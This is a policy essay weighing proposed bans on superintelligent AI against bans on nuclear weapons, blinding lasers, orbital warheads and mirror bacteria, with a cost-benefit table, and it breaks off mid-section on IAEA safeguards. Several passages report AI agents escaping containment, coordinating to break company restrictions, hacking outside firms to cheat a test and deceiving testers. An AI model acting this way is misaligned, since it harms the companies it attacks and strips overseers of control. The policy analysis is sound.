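# Banning AI above a capability threshold, compared with bans on drugs, nuclear materials and biological weapons

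## What the proposed bans on advanced AI would forbid

A ban on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would make it unlawful to build, hold or run AI systems above some level of ability. Politicians, researchers and campaign groups have proposed several such bans since October 2025. Most target superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has yet built such a system, so governments would be adopting these bans before the forbidden thing exists, or before it has done the harm that people fear. Supporters point out that governments already forbid some drugs, the private holding of nuclear explosives and all biological weapons. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the main American bill, compare its prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. How well such comparisons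 hold depends on what the law would forbid, which differs considerably between proposals.

### How developers train a model

A large AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out close to random, and training adjusts them. A computer feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Developers then train the model further on conversations and on tasks with checkable answers, such as writing programs that must run, and reinforce the outputs they want.

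No one writes down the rules by which a finished AI model behaves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and stresses that no one can adjust them by hand to give a model a particular goal. Much of the case for a ban starts from this limitation, because a developer may end up with a system that makes and pursues plans, and have no reliable way to check which plans it will pursue.

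Training takes a great deal of computation, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ordinary computers would take too long to do this, so frontier developers use thousands of specialised chips at once. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common type, at about $500,000.

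This expensive training produces a file of model weights, and anyone who copies it can run the model without repeating the training, on much less hardware than the training took. A law against large training runs can therefore target the warehouses of scarce equipment they require, but a law against possessing a finished model has to control something that fits on a few disks.

### Superintelligence and the models of late 2026

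Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs at about human level across all mental tasks, and most writers expect it to arrive before superintelligence. Recursive self-improvement means AI that designs better AI, which in turn designs still better AI. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AGI because, they argue, an AI that could automate AI research might lead to a substantially superhuman one within months or a few years.

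As of the end of 2026, the leading AI models can write software, break into computer systems and do part of the work of AI research. OpenAI released a model called Astra on 3 September, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Writing in Reason in November, Del Schlangen cites an estimate by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, that models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI, Anthropic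 and Meta have each acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems.

Schlangen argues that the American bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories already run, because its sponsors say today's models have traits on its forbidden list. If that reading is right, the bill would ban existing technology to prevent harm that has not yet occurred.

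### Five things that people call a ban

The word "ban" covers at least five legal instruments, and most of the proposals combine several.

The American bill would ban superintelligence permanently, with no condition for lifting the ban. Any later Congress could still repeal the law, but the burden would fall on those who wanted the change.

A pause lasts until some condition is met, so its length depends on the condition. The American bill would also pause "advanced AI development", a wider category than superintelligence, until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules. Officials could meet that condition within a year or two if they wished. Scher and colleagues would wait until researchers have solved the problem of aligning AI with human interests, which they think could take decades. If nobody can ever show that the condition has been met, the pause is in effect a permanent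 ban. A pause can also apply to something other than AI systems. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres to buy time for federal safeguards.

A licence requirement bans an activity for anyone who lacks permission. It assumes that some applicants will get permission, so it suits people who think careful developers can build advanced AI safely. It is stricter than a duty to submit to tests, which Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025 would impose. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes the bill's mandatory testing programme at the US Department of Energy, with daily fines for developers who don't take part.

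Under a limit on deployment alone, a company could train any model it liked but could not release it. The limit would not cover models that misbehave inside the company that made them, and some of the incidents that most alarm supporters of a ban are of this kind. According to the Sanders office, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to notice.

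A limit on development or possession applies at that earlier stage. The American bill, as Schlangen describes it, would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a covered system, and it counts internal use as deployment. The British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would make it an offence to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligent system. It would require a court to order the destruction of the weights after a conviction, but it has no separate offence of possession, so someone who merely kept a copied file might not be covered.

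### From an essay to legislation

The idea of giving up a dangerous technology in advance predates current AI models. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent, but did not draft a law or propose a date for relinquishment.

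In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text. Although the signatories call it a prohibition, the statement describes a pause that would end once scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and the plan has "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from left and right. The statement's brevity let many people sign it, but it leaves out who would certify the scientific consensus, how to measure public buy-in and how to enforce the prohibition.

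A month later, Scher and colleagues supplied many of the missing mechanisms in a paper that includes the full text of a model treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. The coalition would cap the computation anyone may use for training, locate existing AI chips and move large clusters of them into monitored facilities. It would also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would undermine these checks. People could keep using existing models.

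The paper proposes a treaty rather than a national law because developers elsewhere could catch up with a country that paused alone. Its authors estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if only the United States paused. If the United States and China both paused while everyone else continued, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and the authors add that nobody knows how far current AI is from superintelligence. They acknowledge that the treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also accept that bans "are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies", but argue that superintelligence is an exception. No government has adopted the text, and the authors think the political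 will does not yet exist.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The Senate bill, S. 5493, pairs the permanent prohibition with the pause and would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements for a ban. The sponsors present the pause partly as a way to hold companies to their word, since OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised in some form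 to stop or delay development if it outran their safeguards.

Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the same report. President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he described AI as a race that the United States must win. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, for taking superintelligence seriously but told reporters that he preferred "a more measured approach".

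In Britain the campaign began outside Parliament with the advocacy group ControlAI, which wrote its bill with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The group had already supported a short debate in the House of Lords on 29 January 2026, in which the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers about their plans for an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. ControlAI's draft has three purposes: to prevent the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom, to monitor and restrict its precursors (the ingredients, skills and research steps that lead to it), and to push ministers towards a treaty. To that end, the Home Secretary would have to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year and report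 annually to Parliament on the negotiations.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government had already declined to back it. Ministers do not consider a ban the "right approach", but they were exploring narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament set the second reading, a bill's first full debate, for 13 November. Without government support the bill is unlikely to pass, since it is a private members' bill and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that these very rarely become law.

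Two further American plans focus on self-improvement. In late September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, gave CNBC a summary of a planned Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the agency would also license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory. The plan is therefore mostly a licensing scheme with a conditional prohibition at its centre, though headlines called it a ban.

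Casar moved in a similar direction in November, when he posted the words "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. He too spoke of a limit that would hold until people have better control of the situation. When asked how the narrower ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Schlangen objects that this bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it or settle for the narrower one.

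### Public support

A poll of American adults offers some encouragement to supporters of a ban. In it, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. These figures come from a reader's comment under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post that announced the October statement.

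Campaigners circulated the 64% figure to promote a prohibition, and it predates the American and British bills to ban superintelligence. The survey question also included a condition, proof of safety, that few people would reject in the abstract and that requires respondents to give up nothing. The result is good evidence that a majority would support at least a pause, but much weaker evidence of support for a permanent prohibition or a treaty that gives up medical and economic benefits for decades.

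## The argument from existing bans, and whether acting before harm is justified

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence usually compare it to older bans in a sentence or two and leave the reader to fill in the rest. Spelled out, the argument from existing bans has six premises:

1. Superintelligence could do grave and irreversible harm.
2. Governments may forbid a thing before it does any harm.
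3. The law can define the thing it forbids.
4. Governments can detect violations.
5. Governments can stop violators.
6. The ban costs less than the harm it averts.

If all six premises hold, governments should adopt the ban. This section examines premises 1, 2 and 6. The other three depend on how controls on nuclear materials, drugs and biological weapons work in practice, and each can be partly true. A ban that stops most violators still lowers the risk, and how much it does so matters a good deal for premise 6.

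### What an analogy can show

A comparison with an older ban might show that a new ban is legitimate, that it can work, or how to write it. Sanders and Casar are arguing for legitimacy when they compare the prison terms in their bill with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If a state may imprison someone for building a nuclear weapon, it may presumably imprison someone for building something that could kill more people. This comparison doesn't show how to find people who break the ban.

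Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, the group behind the British bill, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that governments could trace the ingredients of superintelligence much as they trace those of nuclear weapons. He notes that one Taiwanese company makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company builds the machines it needs to do so. António Guterres, as secretary-general of the United Nations, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024).

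Success at one of these tasks does not carry over to the others. Almost every government agrees that biological weapons are illegitimate, yet the Soviet Union joined the treaty against them and went on making them in secret. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list technologies that American law has held back, including new drugs, housing and nuclear power. They consider most of this regulation a mistake, and say that the US drug regulator kills far more people by delaying good medicines than it saves by blocking bad ones. Their list is decent evidence that governments can hold a technology back, but it is harder to use in support of premise 6 because, by their own account, most of these restrictions did more harm than good.

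Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, object to designing rules by analogy at all. They describe an "analogy trap" in which lawmakers treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and end up with overlapping rules that contradict one another. Klyman and Piliero grant that AI resembles nuclear weapons in posing catastrophic risks and needing scarce physical inputs, but they think the differences matter more. AI has countless ordinary uses, dozens of private firms develop it, and it "has not yet caused mass deaths". This last difference bears directly on premise 2.

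### Bans that came before the harm

Ordinary law often punishes people who have not hurt anyone. A drunk driver commits an offence even if he gets home safely, and so does a man who keeps plutonium in his garage. But legislators wrote drink-driving laws after drunk drivers had killed people, and Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Drug laws followed widespread addiction. Several states had built biological weapons before the 1972 treaty banned them, and Japan had used them in China. The three regimes that supporters cite most often are therefore poor precedents for forbidding something that has never hurt anyone. Better precedents have to come from smaller, more unusual bans.

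In October 1995 a conference of states adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons. It forbids the use and transfer of lasers designed specifically to blind people permanently. The parties gave up one way of injuring enemy soldiers, whom they could still lawfully shoot. No army had yet used such weapons on any scale, though a Chinese manufacturer was already showing one at arms fairs. The protocol still allows armies to use lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and disabling enemy sensors, even if these sometimes blind a soldier by accident. It also does not ban developing or keeping blinding lasers.

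The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit. Both superpowers could already build warheads and launch satellites, but neither had much use for orbital weapons, because missiles in silos and submarines were more accurate and easier to command. The treaty did not restrict those missiles, although they cross space on the way to their targets. The Soviet Union did want a weapon close to what the treaty banned, and it deployed a missile that would carry its warhead part of the way round the Earth and bring it down before it completed an orbit. The United States chose not to call this a violation. The ban came under more direct strain in 2024, when American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied it, and then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

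The closest parallel to superintelligence is the mirror bacterium, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria both recognise their targets largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium from spreading through people, animals and crops.

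In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists set out this danger in the journal *Science*. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that such organisms would be safe. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* presents their appeal as a warning about the living world as a whole. Some of the scientists had earlier hoped to build a mirror cell. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might build one in ten to thirty years.

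The American government has since acted on part of the recommendation. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which nominally took effect on 20 July, bars federal agencies from funding dangerous experiments, including the creation of mirror organisms. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Private laboratories that take no federal money can still do this work, and according to a footnote, only a statute could stop all of it. In September a Chinese report on the policy, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), found that no government had yet outlawed mirror-life research by statute, and that scientists disagreed about whether to do so at this stage.

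Here too the parties have given up little. The synthetic biologist John Glass says "pretty much everyone" thinks that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Researchers do want mirror molecules, which might make better medicines, and the harder argument is over how far towards a living cell they may go. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some of the worried scientists want a ban but would settle for heavy restriction.

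Stronger objections have come from scientists who work on the other experiments that the July policy covers, such as those that make a germ spread more easily. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training, and that prohibiting research to detect, prevent and treat illness is a risk. The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, defends the ban as covering research that carries the highest risks "without commensurate benefits". That is easy to believe about mirror bacteria, but people who work on tuberculosis or influenza do not believe it about their own research.

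These bans are good evidence for premise 2. Few people think governments overstepped their authority by keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, or that an agency must wait for the first mirror epidemic before withdrawing a grant. The bans are much weaker evidence that governments will forgo something they badly want. Nobody in 1967 was trying to sell warheads in orbit, whereas Miotti quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing his company as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company.

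Supporters reply that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes this argument in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), and Miotti says much the same. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence would resemble the orbital ban, because its parties would give up only something none of them could use. But a government can agree with this and still want the steps towards superintelligence, each of which brings better software, better weapons and more revenue. It may also believe that its own engineers will keep control, so the shared interest Browne describes exists only among governments that already accept his view of the danger.

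### Technologies that nobody built

States have also chosen not to build weapons when no treaty required it. Most people underestimate how often this has happened, because weapons that were never built are easily forgotten. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust over an enemy, even after negotiations for a ban had failed. The physicist Edward Teller drew up plans for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Governments have begun or considered more than thirty nuclear weapons programmes, and most of these ended without a bomb.

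The abandoned nuclear programmes are better evidence than the ban on orbital weapons, because several of those governments wanted the bomb and had the means to pursue it. Still, it is hard to tell afterwards whether a ministry dropped a project because it feared the consequences, ran out of money or lost a dispute with another ministry. Most of these projects also took many years, earned nothing before completion and depended on a single official sponsor, so one decision could end them. AI developers, by contrast, sell each model while developing the next, and if one company stops, its competitors gain customers.

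### Whether a law can forbid what does not exist

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, replied to Miotti in Persuasion with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." As a general rule this is false. Nobody had put a nuclear weapon in orbit when the Outer Space Treaty banned doing so in 1967, and mirror bacteria could also be banned before anyone makes one.

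Kaplan's better objection, in the body of the article, is that no clear test separates a superintelligent system from existing AI, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that doesn't. Mirror bacteria do not exist, but a chemist can say exactly what would count as one because the definition refers to its molecular structure. Superintelligence is usually defined by what a system can do compared with humans, which engineers cannot determine from a design before they build it. Kaplan's objection therefore counts against premise 3, that the law can define what it forbids, but not against premise 2. Kaplan concludes that an effective ban would have to stop all related research and withdraw the leading models from sale, which would make it far more expensive than its supporters admit.

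### How grave and how likely the harm is

Browne compares the present situation with the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne says that leading scientists report no such reassurance about superintelligence, and warn that they see no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than humans. A further difference is that a nuclear weapon cannot improve or copy itself, or resist being switched off.

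The comparison is partly fair, but lacking a calculation that shows superintelligence is safe is not the same as having one that shows it is dangerous. The physicists of 1945 could do their calculation because they knew a great deal about the nuclear reactions involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a trained model will behave once it is far more capable than today's. Premise 1 is only that superintelligence *could* do grave and irreversible harm, which is hard to deny. To justify an expensive ban, supporters also need some idea of how likely that harm is.

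*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from an AI that pursues the wrong goals, a speculative risk. A risk is speculative in their sense if we do not know whether it is truly zero and further research could tell us. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was going to either hit or miss, and more observations settled which. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that have not happened yet, so more observation would not bring it close to zero or one.

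Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to notice early if an AI takes its orders too literally. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. Some AI systems do deceive their testers, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

AI differs from the asteroid example because someone may have to build superintelligence to find out whether it is controllable, whereas astronomers could observe the asteroid without making it any more likely to hit. If small failures reliably come before large ones, as in the case of the robot, developers can learn as they go and a ban is premature. If a system can behave well in tests and badly once it has enough power, the test results will be reassuring until it has that power. The AI Futures Project's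 *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, takes the second view. Among other things, it disputes that people can contain the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them, and that strict speed limits constrain AI progress.

Events in 2026 have not settled this. In July an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kaplan finds the episode reassuring, because OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced attacks, and once free the model finished its task and reported the results. That is some evidence against the idea that machines form ambitions of their own. It is less reassuring about whether people can control them, since the model attacked an outside company to cheat on a test. Premise 1 also does not require an AI to want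 anything, since a system that pursues an assigned goal by means nobody approved could do a great deal of damage.

Critics have also changed their position. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls advanced AI transformative. All three expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI that automates AI research. They doubt that this is close, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. Their main disagreement with supporters of a ban is now about the remedy. They want society to become better at absorbing shocks, which they call resilience, and think that aligning the models is only one part of the defence. Resilience is an attractive policy for harms that people can recover from, but a poor one for extinction, because no one would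 be left to recover.

### The sum that a ban has to pass

Premise 6 can be written as an inequality. A ban is worth its cost if

**(p − q) × L > B + E**

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe without the ban, *q* is the chance with it, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, *B* is the value of the benefits that people forgo, and *E* is the cost of enforcement, including the cost to liberty. The left side is the expected loss that the ban averts. If a ban changes nothing, *q* equals *p* and the left side is zero, however terrible the catastrophe.

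The numbers below are invented for illustration. Everything is counted in lives, with money and lost freedom converted at whatever rate seems right to the supporter and the sceptic. The ban lasts twenty years in a world of 8 billion people, where about 60 million die each year. The supporter thinks the forbidden AI would have prevented 5% of those deaths, and the sceptic thinks 20%.

| | Supporter | Sceptic |
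|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without the ban (*p*) | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the ban (*q*) | 5% | 0.05% |
| Loss (*L*) | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Expected loss averted, (*p* − *q*) × *L* | 1.2 billion | 4 million |
| Benefits forgone (*B*) | 60 million | 240 million |
| Enforcement (*E*) | 20 million | 60 million |
| Total cost, *B* + *E* | 80 million | 300 million |

The ban's expected benefit is 15 times its cost on the supporter's estimates, but only 1/75 of its cost on the sceptic's. If the supporter accepts the sceptic's costs but not the sceptic's probabilities, the benefit still exceeds the cost, by 1.2 billion to 300 million. If the supporter accepts the sceptic's probabilities but not the sceptic's costs, the benefit falls short, at 4 million against 80 million. The two disagree about costs by a factor of about four and about *p* − *q* by a factor of 300,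 so the result depends mainly on the probabilities. To break even, the ban has to lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point on the supporter's costs and by 3.75 points on the sceptic's.

One may think *p* − *q* is small because catastrophe is very unlikely, or because it is quite likely but the ban would do little to prevent it. Someone who puts *p* at 20% and *q* at 19.5% should reject the ban even if they accept the supporter's estimate of the costs. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gives both reasons in a statement on the American bill. He says that many of the worst risks "remain speculative", and that China will not stop because the United States does, so a ban would hand Beijing the lead while "doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". The second reason is a strong objection to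 a ban in one country but a weaker one to the treaty that Miotti proposes, whose members would answer an outsider's attempt with sanctions and export controls. One may doubt, though, that China and the United States would both join.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the cards in the deck. For AI catastrophe there is no set of similar past events and no exact model, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They also point out that some people count everyone who might ever live as part of the loss. They are right to distrust the result, because *L* becomes so large that almost any reduction in risk, however tiny, justifies almost any ban.

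These are good reasons not to treat the table's output as a finding, but they don't count against a ban in particular, because a government that declines to act is also betting on the size of *p* − *q*, with no better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise favoring policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. A pause that expires on a fixed date meets that standard better than a permanent ban, although either would do some harm if the risk were zero.

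### What people would forgo

Castro expects more capable AI to speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. Kaplan adds that advanced AI might protect humanity from other disasters, for example by designing vaccines against engineered viruses or helping to avert an asteroid strike. If so, a ban raises some risks of catastrophe while lowering others, and *q* should include the increase. Kaplan also says self-driving vehicles could prevent 80 to 90% of the million or more road deaths each year. Over the twenty years in the table, that would save at least 16 million lives.

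Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills everyone. This is true, but it persuades only people who already agree with them about the danger. If catastrophe has a 20% chance of wiping out the benefits, the sceptic's 240 million lives fall to an expected 192 million. The forgone benefits nearly disappear only if catastrophe is nearly certain.

Their better reply is that the ban can be narrow. People could keep today's chatbots, the self-driving car industry could continue, and medical AI could be exempt if it stayed under supervision and did not become too general. Under that ban, most of Kaplan's 16 million lives do not belong in *B*. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that how much governments could safely permit would depend on how well they could check what AI chips were doing. A failure of detection under premise 4 would therefore also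 increase the losses under premise 6. The American bill's wider pause on "advanced AI development" could sacrifice more than the narrow ban if it lasted long.

Castro's claim that the benefits are already tangible while the worst risks are speculative is also lopsided. The tangible benefits come from existing models, which a narrow ban would leave in use. The ban would forgo only the benefits of models that nobody has built, and these are about as speculative as the risks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give a reason to think these benefits are smaller than enthusiasts suppose, though they do not offer it in defence of a ban. They argue that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years and institutions change slowly. If hospitals and firms need a decade to absorb the models we have, we would lose less by pausing new ones in the meantime.

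### Liberty and the concentration of power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that some of a ban's drawbacks should not be weighed in a calculation. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Many reasonable people reject the belief that AI threatens human extinction. But supporters of a ban can use the same principle. A company that builds superintelligence exposes everyone to whatever risk it carries, including people who reasonably reject the company's assurances and have no way to opt out. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this argument assumes the risk is large enough to worry about, so the dispute again depends on *p*.

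They also argue that limiting who may have powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation, concentrates power. In their view, export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on publishing model weights leave the technology with a few firms and governments, increase market concentration and create single points of failure. They would rather make powerful AI widely available, so that more people can use it for defence. Supporters of a ban answer that a race also concentrates power, since only a few companies can afford to take part, and Browne thinks the winner would be a machine that strips every state of its sovereignty.

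The two sides are partly discussing different policies. A licensing scheme protects licence holders from competition, but a cap that applies to everyone need not, because competitors can catch up with leaders who cannot advance beyond it. How much an unrestrained race would concentrate power depends on how AI develops. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case no single company would end up in charge. If AI instead begins to improve itself, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and the race would give the leader more power than any regulator has ever held.

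Even a universal cap needs someone to enforce it, and the worry about authoritarian power is hardest to answer here. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest off-switches in AI chips and emergency shutdown procedures for large data centres, which would give whoever controlled the switches power over much of the economy. Enforcement might also become more intrusive over time. Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could within a few years reduce the resources needed to build superintelligence to a level that nobody can monitor. He offers this as a reason to act soon, but if the banned system could be built in an ordinary office, enforcers would have to choose between letting the ban fail and inspecting a great many offices. A ban might delay this, because money and talent would leave the field and progress would slow. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted goes further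 and restricts the research itself, which adds limits on what scientists may study to the ban's drawbacks.

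## Nuclear materials: control by measuring a scarce substance

Every nuclear explosive requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which very few people can make. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Enriching it means separating atoms that are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by about 1%, which takes a plant full of precise machines. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% uranium-235 or more, and weapons designers prefer about 90%. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. This extraction, called reprocessing, requires thick shielding and remote handling.

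Governments therefore have a fairly small number of large, expensive plants to watch, and inspectors can weigh what those plants produce. Governments also keep bomb designs secret, but international control focuses mainly on the material. Klyman and Piliero compare enrichment and reprocessing to the specialised chips needed to train an advanced AI model.

### A treaty that leaves five states armed

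The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body with close ties to the United Nations, inspect their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to use nuclear technology for power, medicine and research, and all members undertake to negotiate towards disarmament.

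The treaty counts any state that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They may keep their nuclear weapons but may not help anyone else get them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it by building their own.

This ban applies only to newcomers, and anyone who cites it as a precedent for a general ban on superintelligence should say so. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, is a closer precedent because it forbids the weapons to everyone. More than seventy states have joined it, none of which has nuclear weapons.

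The unequal bargain has also caused lasting resentment. Members review the treaty about every five years, and the latest review ended in deadlock, the third in a row to fail, according to Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026). An AI treaty on the same model would let whoever built superintelligence first keep it, which is roughly the outcome supporters of a ban most want to avoid. Their advantage over the negotiators of 1968 is that no state owns a superintelligence yet, so none would have to give one up.

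### How safeguards work

The IAEA's checks, which it calls safeguards, are mostly a form of bookkeeping. A government first declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of every facility that handles it. Inspectors compare the design with the actual building. The operator then keeps a ledger of everything that enters and leaves, and from time to time measures everything on the premises. The IAEA compares the ledger with the measurement:

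**material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock**

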